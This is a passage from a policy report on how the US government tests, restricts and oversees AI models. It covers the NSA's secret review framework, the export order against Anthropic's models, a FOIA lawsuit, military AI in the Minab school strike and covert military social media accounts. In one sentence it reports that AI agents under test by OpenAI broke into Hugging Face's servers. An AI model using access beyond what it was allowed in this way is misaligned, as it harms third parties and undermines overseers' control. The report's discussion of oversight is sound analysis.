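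The order does not require anyone to publish results or report them to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that it also leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and provides no new money. The paper warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that invents facts in an intelligence report could pass easily.

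### Tester, defender and spy

The NSA had conflicting jobs long before it tested AI. Its hackers collect foreign intelligence, which is easier when software has flaws that nobody else knows about. Its cybersecurity staff protect American systems, which usually means telling manufacturers about the same flaws. The government has a procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for spying.

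The best-known failure involved a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA reportedly exploited for years. The agency warned Microsoft only in early 2017, after someone had stolen its hacking tool for the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March, the thieves published the tool in April, and in May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including some in British hospitals.

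An AI model that can quickly find many software flaws makes this conflict worse. The June order also gave the NSA a part in a new clearinghouse for getting such flaws repaired, which the White House launched in July as GOLD EAGLE. But an agency that breaks into foreign computers may now learn about unrepaired flaws in widely used products before the people who use them. The other agencies in the clearinghouse will often know about the same flaws, which should make it harder for the NSA to keep one secret.

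The tests create a similar problem, because the NSA may want to use a model it considers too dangerous for others. The order allows restrictions on how the government uses a model during the 30 days, but the public does not know whether the framework contains any.

The NSA's parent department is also a customer for AI models. The Congressional Research Service reports that three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The memorandum also requires the systems they adopt to be reliable and controllable. A tester who found that a model was neither reliable nor controllable would be delaying adoption that the president had ordered agencies to speed up.

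None of this shows that the NSA has misused a model or softened a test result. But the agency once misdescribed a fairly simple phone-records tool to the surveillance court for more than two years, so outsiders have good reason to want someone else to check its work. Its inspector general could audit the testing, though the president can dismiss the inspector general too.

Theft is another worry. The NSA has lost dangerous tools before, and the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

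### The export order of 12 June

An order from the Commerce Department, not the NSA, first tested the government's power over a model seven weeks before the framework was ready. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees, from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for the government's rules on AI models.

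Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, known software flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that Amazon had apparently warned officials.

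Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the problem, and the public heard only its side because the government published neither its order nor its reasons. According to Anthropic, US officials and the British AI institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. If so, one part of the government withdrew a model soon after another part had tested it, and nobody has said publicly whether the testers agreed.

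The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials have often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but they had never used one so broadly.

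On 26 June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the company had agreed to security commitments.

OpenAI avoided a similar order by agreeing to a limited release. Also on 26 June, it launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sobhan (2026) calls them "vetted partners" in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, quoted OpenAI as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

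### Is it a licence?

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. The next day, officials explained it to selected companies and said they would not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details and that firms left out of the meetings still knew little about it. Semafor reported concern in the industry that those firms might not volunteer for the review with so little information.

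Under one leaked provision, the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A source told Axios that the system relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that by late August the NSA's deputy director was saying the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. The deputy director would not name the companies taking part. If the agency gets what it wants, a developer that stays out will be conspicuous.

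Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the national security law publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question had become urgent in September, when the White House asked American companies to keep new models from British testers.

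In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the administration now determines what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. No single step amounts to a licence, but a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products overnight will treat a request as an order. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 exactly two weeks after the action against Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also used the phrase "de facto licensing" in comments to Semafor, so the complaint doesn't come only from the president's usual opponents.

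Conner also thinks the export order contradicted Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any mandatory licensing. This overstates the legal conflict, because the disclaimer applies only to the section on model testing, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls. The administration could therefore comply with the executive order and still stop a release. But the disclaimer offers companies little protection if officials can get the same result under a different law.

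An official licensing system might treat companies better, because an applicant could normally read the criteria, get reasons for a refusal and appeal. Executive Order 14409 creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and a company that withholds a model at the government's request may have no formal decision to challenge. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set by statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

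In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei also reported that the NSA was scrutinising unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally slowing their release. The article named neither the models nor their developers, and the "several models" may include the two that Anthropic withdrew in June. Even so, the report suggests that the NSA has real influence over releases under a programme the government describes as voluntary.

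The rejections are a sign that officials will act on a finding that hurts an American company, which CAISI's published work does not show. They are weaker evidence that officials would act on a finding about the government's own AI, since VandeHei reports no case in which testers persuaded the Pentagon or the NSA's own hackers to stop using a model.

### The lawsuit over the secret rules

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four government offices, under the Freedom of Information Act, for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms for taking part and the legal authority behind the programme. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold. It sued the offices on 1 September. The White House official who announced the framework had indicated that it was unclassified, but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in the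 complaint.

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explained that the nonprofit sued because the administration was deciding which companies could release products and which customers got them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts, and had a history of using regulation to reward and punish companies. The complaint also raised a safety concern. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and independent evaluators had published detailed accounts of what went wrong, but people working to prevent a repeat cannot tell whether the government's framework tests for this kind of failure.

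By mid-September the White House science office had released a first batch of 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages disclosed little beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions, science adviser Michael Kratsios and chief technology officer Ethan Klein.

The two sides then reached an agreement. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms companies received for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the records showing the legal authority for both programmes. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government still declined to produce the key documents. In a letter of 30 October, officials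 said they had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part.

The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list describing each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. The table summarises the account in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

| Record | Date | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and executive privileges |
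| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | Executive privileges |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, so claiming it is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been wrong. President Obama's 2009 order on classification allowed officials to classify a document after someone had requested it, but required them to consider each document separately, with a senior official taking part in or directing the work.

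The government's claim of privilege for internal deliberations may not cover the framework. That privilege protects advice given before a decision, and courts have generally not let agencies use it to hide rules they actually apply. A finished framework looks more like a rule than like advice. But the government also claims the privilege for presidential communications, which is broader.

On legal authority, the government pointed only to the draft order, which includes a discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch. A government can keep its lawyers' advice confidential, as is normal, and still tell the public which law it is relying on.

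According to the index, the government sent the first message about trusted partners on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release and five weeks before the date on the framework. So officials were clearing organisations for early access before the rules were finished. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

The government says it took the names from confidential customer lists. That is a fair reason to protect some of them, but keeping all of them secret means nobody outside the process can rule out favouritism. Conner offers the hypothetical example of an administration that gives the Republican Party early access to a model before an election but refuses the Democrats.

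Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November. A judge can inspect withheld records in private, though courts usually defer to officials on national security.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The government was testing and restricting Anthropic's models while also fighting the company over how the military could use them. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to give the Defense Department full access to Claude because it thought the contract language would let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Fortune (2026).

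The department wanted permission for all lawful uses. It has a reasonable case, because an army cannot easily depend on a tool whose maker might object during an operation, and voters elect governments, not AI companies. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to reassure the public that the contract language would not permit the uses Anthropic feared. The essay *All Lawful Use* argues that this language offers little protection, because the laws on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons have wide loopholes.

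In February the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which limited the use of its products by military agencies and defence contractors. The law on such risks mainly covers suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. According to public accounts, the department acted because Anthropic insisted on conditions. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work almost immediately.

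In early June, Hegseth rejected Anthropic's petition to change the designation, and Fortune reported on 11 June that litigation in federal court was still unresolved. The Commerce Department issued its export order the next day. Just Security noted that this led some people to suspect the government was singling Anthropic out, and Transformer found it hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a company that officials disliked. The timing does not prove a motive, and different departments issued the designation and the export order. The administration was still defending the designation in court after the framework was finished in August, according to the Center for American Progress.

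In the same year, the US government was Anthropic's customer, tested its models and punished the company. Maven, the military's targeting system, had reportedly run on Claude. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so its director, who sets the threshold for covered models, reports to Hegseth, who rejected Anthropic's petition.

There is no public evidence that Hegseth has influenced a test, but this arrangement makes even an honest result less credible. If the NSA finds a serious fault in an Anthropic model, people may see the finding as revenge. If it quickly clears a model from a company that accepted the Pentagon's terms, they may see the clearance as a reward. A company negotiating limits on military use also knows that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, will examine its next model. It might give up a limit to avoid a delay, even if no one has threatened it.

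### The encryption findings and the case for the NSA

The main argument for giving this work to the NSA is its skill. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to attack the best models and cope with an unexpected encryption crisis. That may be unfair to CAISI, which has done competent tests of its own. But few organisations employ as many experienced hackers and codebreakers as the NSA, and Budd called its expertise "critical" while defending CAISI.

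Classifying the benchmark is also sensible, for the same reasons as keeping some of CAISI's test questions and results secret. An article in Just Security praised the order for creating a government measure of when a model becomes dangerous, which a binding system would need. It mainly criticized the administration for not making the review mandatory.

Events in autumn 2026 gave the NSA's supporters their best example. Encryption protects bank payments, messages and much else online by relying on mathematical problems too hard to solve in practice. During the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

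According to VandeHei, the administration asked the companies to pause this work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. The matter stayed secret for months. At the start of December, sooner than the companies had expected, the NSA publicly warned organisations to upgrade their encryption and published guidance on how to do it. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

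VandeHei called this "smart, proactive thinking", which seems fair. An announcement in the summer could have prompted others to look for the same weaknesses before anyone had advice on what to do. The NSA told everyone to upgrade even though its codebreakers might have gained from a longer silence, which is evidence against the suspicion that the agency always puts spying first.

It is weaker evidence than it looks because the NSA could not ensure that the discovery stayed secret. At least two companies had made it independently, so others might soon do the same, and any of them could have gone public. A weakness known only to the NSA would be a harder test of its priorities, but the public would probably never hear about it.

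The encryption findings were technical results that could have helped an attacker, and the companies disclosed them in outline within months. The framework, by contrast, is seven pages of rules with no announced release date. The government could publish most of those rules, and the number of models it has rejected, without revealing the benchmark or any unfixed flaw.

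## Military AI and the Minab school strike

The NSA's hacking tests reveal little about what happens when an army uses AI to choose targets. The Pentagon relies mainly on its own offices to find that out, and in 2025 it severely cut two of them. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile that was almost certainly American hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Nine months later, the Pentagon had not published its findings, and the public did not know what part AI had played.

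### The office that checks whether weapons work

In 1983, Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational tests run by the armed services and reports to Congress every year. In these tests, ordinary troops use a weapon in realistic conditions. An operational test of an AI targeting system could reveal problems that an evaluation of the model alone would miss, such as tired analysts approving the software's suggestions without checking them.

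On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that the law did not require. He expected to save $300 million a year and argued that redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons to the troops. Testing does take time, but the order left the office with 30 of its 126 authorised civilian positions, 106 of which had been filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*.

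GAO, Congress's audit body, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June. The remaining staff told GAO they had more programmes to assess, or programmes in fields they did not know. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They also worried that the services might use a faster purchasing route to skip some tests.

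The office also cut its list of programmes, later removing 90 of the 173 it had in May 2025. Some had ended or merged with others, but in some cases the office decided oversight was no longer necessary. Even if it added no new programmes, the load still rose from about 1.6 programmes per civilian employee to 2.8.

The office has recovered a little. It lost access to some test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, but then regained it. It gained a technical director and a section for space and strategic weapons, and GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes. By June 2026 the office was reviewing its workload because Congress had asked about it.

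A fully staffed office might not have prevented the Minab strike, because the office tests weapon systems rather than individual entries in a target list. But it could have tested how a targeting system handles an entry that is ten years out of date.

### The civilian-harm programme

In August 2021 an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, because officers had mistaken an aid worker for a terrorist. The following year Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, approved a plan to make such mistakes rarer. The plan set up a centre to study past errors and placed specialists in the commands that plan strikes, to help commanders understand where civilians lived, worked and went to school. Congress wrote the centre into law in December 2022.

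The department began to close the programme in early 2025, soon after Hegseth took office. Wyoming Public Media's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) describes the result as a dramatic reduction rather than an abolition. Because Congress requires the office, a defence secretary cannot lawfully abolish it, but can leave it with hardly any staff.

These cuts bear more directly on Minab than the cuts to weapons testing, because the specialists' job was to question whether a supposed military building was still one. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, says that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He warns that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. Militaries could ask suppliers for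 tools that help prevent them, but he says they rarely do.

### GAO's study of ten military AI uses

The department has a policy called Responsible AI, which is supposed to make its AI systems safe and trustworthy. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a GAO report published on 14 October, examines how well the policy was working. GAO belongs to Congress, so the defence secretary can't dismiss its head or stop it from publishing.

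GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two commands (Special Operations and Cyber), and three agencies. Two of the agencies, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, later came under scrutiny over Minab. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, more than six months before the strike. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the main answers, listed below.

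| Subject | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four had none |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six offices had identified some, four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

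The tenets are six broad aims that the department adopted in 2021, such as giving troops good reason to trust a system and building safety into its requirements, the formal statements of what it must do. If no requirement covers safety or human control, testers have no basis for failing the system on those grounds, and the supplier may have no duty to fix such problems.

Setting up an oversight body seems to have been easier than arranging for someone to monitor what the AI produces. But GAO's survey covered fewer than 3% of the department's AI uses, and GAO warned against generalising from it. The department knew of 378 uses in February 2026 and thought there were more. The offices were also reporting on themselves. Someone who answered "don't know" may have been the wrong person to ask, though that would itself be a bad sign.

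Without relying on the survey, GAO found that the Responsible AI Working Council, where the services are supposed to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. The council has since resumed meeting, but still has no charter stating how often it must do so.

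By February 2026, the Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts, and it was unlikely to fill the rest while the department reorganised the office above it. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished. The Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools did not work on classified systems, and the Air Force complained that suppliers' models were opaque.

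Like the agencies' chief AI officers, the division has to promote AI as well as check it. Officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up AI adoption by building trust in the technology. In January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy put the department on a "wartime footing" and called for an "AI first" force, which makes it fairly clear that promoting AI would take priority over checking it.

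The department agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, a charter for the council and action on staffing. GAO is independent, but its audit was slow, taking 25 months. By the time Congress could read the survey answers, they were more than a year old and the country had been at war for seven months.

### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to find objects in images and video. Commanders now use a broader version, the Maven Smart System from the software company Palantir. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) describes a planning tool that combines intelligence with surveillance, sensor and logistics data on a dashboard. During planning for the Iran campaign, it suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also helps assess damage after a strike. The American version ran partly on Claude, whose maker, Anthropic,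 was then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared much of the list beforehand, so targets were chosen more slowly than they were hit. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which ran the American campaign, confirmed in March that his forces were using AI tools. He said the tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

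By long-standing practice, someone nominates a target, legal advisers review it and a senior commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. This guarantees a human decision but not an informed one. If a commander sees a building marked as a military site, with coordinates and a priority, the soundness of the approval depends on the accuracy of the underlying record.

### How the school came to be a target

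The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that a fence or wall separated it from the base by 2016. The New York Times (2026) found that the watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field, and walls painted blue and pink. The *Post* noted that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Public imagery would have been enough for an analyst to suspect that the building's use had changed.

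The DIA keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. One of the *Post*'s sources thought that either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff was probably responsible for the school's entry. People briefed on the military's preliminary investigation told the *Times* that the DIA's data still labelled the school as a military target, and that officers at Central Command had used that data to create the coordinates for the strike. Officers are supposed to check old data against newer information, such as images from the geospatial agency. In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had done this.

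Two later leaks addressed that question. According to The Decoder's summary, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Three sources told CNN that senior officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the warnings appeared in the target-development platform itself. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises that account. Both accounts can be true, since the platform may have flagged the records as old while only the analyst's note recorded what had changed.

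| Claim | Evidence in public |
|---|---|
| The building had been separate from the base for about ten years | Satellite images |
| A precision weapon hit the school | Satellite images and verified videos |
| The weapon was American | A preliminary military finding that officials leaked; a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the base next door, when only the United States was using Tomahawks in the war |
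| The target data was out of date | Unnamed people briefed on the investigation, in several news reports |
| Officials ignored warnings to recheck it | Three unnamed sources |
| Maven proposed or ranked the school | None |
| A named officer approved the target | None |

Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that even if nobody meant to hit a school, the military clearly had not taken "all feasible precautions", as it is obliged to. For a rough estimate of how much checking was feasible, suppose that comparing one old record with recent images takes an analyst two hours. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 2,000 hours, or a 50-hour week for 40 analysts. The two hours are a guess, and analysts had other urgent work. But the United States and Israel chose when to start the war, and the Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" preparing their targets.

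### The death toll

Iranian officials reported in March that the strike had killed at least 175 people. State media later reported that it had killed 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182, according to the broadcaster KEYT. Later American reports gave lower totals. In September Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among more than 150 dead, and in November O'Connor reported that 156 civilians had been killed, including 120 children.

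The later counts nearly agree on the number of children killed, which is some reason to prefer them to the figure from state media. The total death toll remains less certain. In July, a letter from more than two dozen senators cited about 120 children killed and a total of at least 175 deaths (U.S. Senate, 2026). The senators wrote that this total would make the strike the American military's deadliest incident for civilians since 1991, when it bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 people.

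### Nine months without published findings

On 5 March, five days after the strike, Reuters reported that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. Two days later President Trump said of the strike, "It was done by Iran", with Hegseth standing beside him. The *Times* published the preliminary findings on 11 March and reported that officials who had seen them were uneasy about the president's statements. The White House replied that the investigation was not over and that the president would accept its results.

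The military then opened a formal investigation, which The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* calls independent. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. In April they sent their findings to Central Command, which was itself responsible for the mistake because its officers had made the coordinates.

Cooper told Congress in May that the case was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. In June KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the investigation was in its final stages. Five days later Trump said, "I don't think it was us." An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

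The senators, all Democrats, wrote to Hegseth and Cooper on 13 July. They demanded the full investigation for Congress, an unclassified version for the public and a plan to prevent a repeat, and gave the administration a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. Other members of Congress had asked whether a human had verified the target, and Military Times reported that they were still waiting for an official explanation.

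An official told KEYT that the delay since April was due to the need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the military. That is believable, since the building had changed use a decade earlier, but it fits poorly with the same story's report that the Pentagon had still not requested the intelligence review by early July.

In September Bloomberg described the unreleased review, citing officials involved in it. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to a summary in a partisan newsletter (Erfan, 2026). The newsletter's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates AI's role, because AI was only one of the four causes the officials named. On 26 November O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

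The United States accounted for two earlier strikes faster, so secrecy alone does not explain the delay in publishing the Minab findings. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had mistaken it for an arms agency, and the CIA's director explained the error to a congressional committee within three months. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Central Command published a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages in under seven months. The president had not publicly blamed the enemy in either case. After the Minab strike the president did, and the findings reportedly contradict his account. Hegseth, who can decide whether to publish them, works for that president.

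### Was the software to blame?

Palantir declined to comment in March. Outlook India reported in September that the company had since said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Officials told the *Times* early on that the cause was probably a common wartime human error, not new technology. One former senior defence official cautioned the *Post* against assuming that Maven was involved, because the United States had been listing targets in Iran for decades and this one was probably already on the list.

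The Belgrade bombing supports them, because the CIA made much the same mistake without AI. The *Times* also reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. If the DIA's entry was wrong before Maven received it, the mistake began with people and a neglected database.

That explains how the error started but not why nobody corrected it before the launch. Maven might have ranked the school highly without showing how old the entry was. It might have shown the age clearly to officers who were too rushed to care. Or it might have played no part in selecting this target but helped produce so many others that nobody had time to recheck the old ones. Palantir would bear some responsibility in the first case and very little in the second. In the third, the commanders who set the pace would be mostly at fault.

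Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Maven in its early days, told the *Post* that getting "current and accurate data" into a model is the biggest challenge. Old intelligence and software could therefore both help explain the strike. A system that passes on an outdated record faster and in a more convincing form can make an old human error harder to catch.

Palantir has an interest in its denial, but the officials who later blamed reliance on AI may also have had an interest in doing so, because blaming a tool can shield the people who used it from blame. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

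### What an outside investigator would have needed

Investigators first need logs, and someone with the authority to order the military and its suppliers to preserve them on the day of the strike. Computer systems often overwrite such records after a few weeks or months. The logs should show which record Maven displayed, who opened it and how long they spent on it, where the coordinates came from, and whether a warning about old data appeared. This information could establish which of the possible explanations is right.

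To repeat the decision, the investigator would also need the exact version of each model, with its settings and instructions. This was urgent because by March the Pentagon was already replacing Claude. A language model may give different answers to the same input, so one run would prove little. The investigator could run the system on the original records 100 times and count how often it recommended the school as a target, then do the same with the analyst's 2019 note added.

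If the system recommended the school 90 times without the note and 5 times with it, the main fault would be the missing link between the note and the database. If it recommended the school 85 times even with the note, the software would have a serious fault of its own. The experiment would be fairly cheap, but only someone with the model, the records and a security clearance could run it.

Operator records would show each person's training, the length of their shifts, the number of targets they had to review and the messages they exchanged. An officer who approved 20 targets in a day would have made a different kind of mistake from one who approved 400. Investigators would also have to interview the officers, who would speak more freely if their words could not be used to punish them.

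These records are spread among Central Command, the two intelligence agencies, Palantir and Anthropic, so the investigator would need a legal right to demand them from companies as well as the government. Some of the records may not exist. The department's AI principles, adopted in 2020, require systems to be "traceable", with auditable methods and data sources, but three of GAO's ten respondents did not know whether anyone would monitor their system's outputs.

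Finally, the investigator would need a right to publish. Judging by the leaks, the military's investigators seem to have had good access, but the public has still seen none of their work. A public version could explain why a school stayed on a target list for about ten years without revealing satellite capabilities or the names of junior officers.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

American air crash investigators have most of these powers. The National Transportation Safety Board opened in 1967, attached to the new Department of Transportation. The department also housed the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, so the board often had to investigate the department that supplied its money and offices. Congress separated the board from the department in a law that took effect in 1975. It reasoned that the board's conclusions might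 criticize other agencies, and that the board could do its work properly only if it were "totally separate and independent" from them.

After a crash, the board's staff take custody of the flight recorders and wreckage. They can subpoena documents and witnesses. The airline, the manufacturer and the FAA supply experts who help establish the facts, but only the board decides on the cause. It usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month. The board's conclusions about the cause cannot be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

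The board cannot enforce its recommendations. In 1972 a cargo door blew open on a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, and the board recommended changes to the doors. The FAA let the manufacturer make changes voluntarily instead of ordering them. In March 1974 the door of another DC-10 came off near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. Because the board had published its recommendations, it was clear that the FAA had been warned.

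The board normally investigates military accidents only when a civilian aircraft is involved. In January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington, killing 67 people. Within six weeks the board published a preliminary report, which revealed more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners came too close to each other near the airport. That summer it questioned Army and FAA officials at public hearings. The Army, which is part of the same department that has withheld the Minab findings, was able to cooperate with an outside investigator whose reports it did not control.

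A military counterpart would have a harder job. Investigators could recover the wreckage from the Potomac collision, but Minab is in enemy territory, and a published report might help Iran hide targets. A strike on a school may be a war crime as well as an accident, so officers might refuse to talk unless the law separated the safety investigation from any prosecution. The armed forces already run a confidential safety investigation apart from the legal one after aircraft crashes.

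The transport board is also less independent than it was. The law allows the president to remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in May 2025 the White House dismissed the vice-chair, Alvin Brown. The Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* has since put that protection in doubt. Separation from the department still helps, because the transport secretary cannot withhold a report the way Hegseth can.

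## Covert persuasion by the US military

Satellite images, videos and witnesses let outsiders work out part of what happened in the Minab strike. A covert influence campaign leaves less evidence because it depends on hiding the government's role from its audience. The US military has used fake social media accounts abroad since about 2010. The public learned about them from technology companies, researchers and reporters, not from the bodies Congress created to oversee the military.

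### The accounts that Meta and Twitter removed

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed two overlapping sets of accounts for deceptive behaviour. They gave some of the data to the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika, a company that maps social networks. Their report, *Unheard Voice* (2022), describes a series of covert campaigns over almost five years. The accounts praised the United States and its allies and criticised Russia, China and Iran. Their operators posed as people living in Europe, Central Asia and the Middle East, sometimes using AI-generated faces, and ran ten sham news outlets covering Central Asia.

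Few people paid attention to the tweets. They received an average of 0.49 likes, and the two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data declared their connection to the US military.

The researchers could not establish who ran the covert accounts because the companies had not shared the technical evidence. Three months later, Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) linked the network to "individuals associated with the US military". Meta had found the network through its own investigation and removed 39 Facebook accounts, 26 Instagram accounts, 16 pages and two groups.

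This kind of exposure depends on what data companies choose to share. Alex Stamos, then director of the Stanford group, indicated that other platforms were less willing to share theirs, according to SC Magazine. When the study came out, some of the Central Asian accounts were still active on Telegram and two Russian social networks.

In September 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon was reviewing its psychological operations. A spokesman, Pat Ryder, confirmed the review but would not say whether the military had run the accounts (Malay Mail, 2022). Ryder defended such operations as lawful and "as old as warfare itself", and said they could include untruthful information aimed at adversaries. The department conducted the review itself and did not publish the results.

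### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

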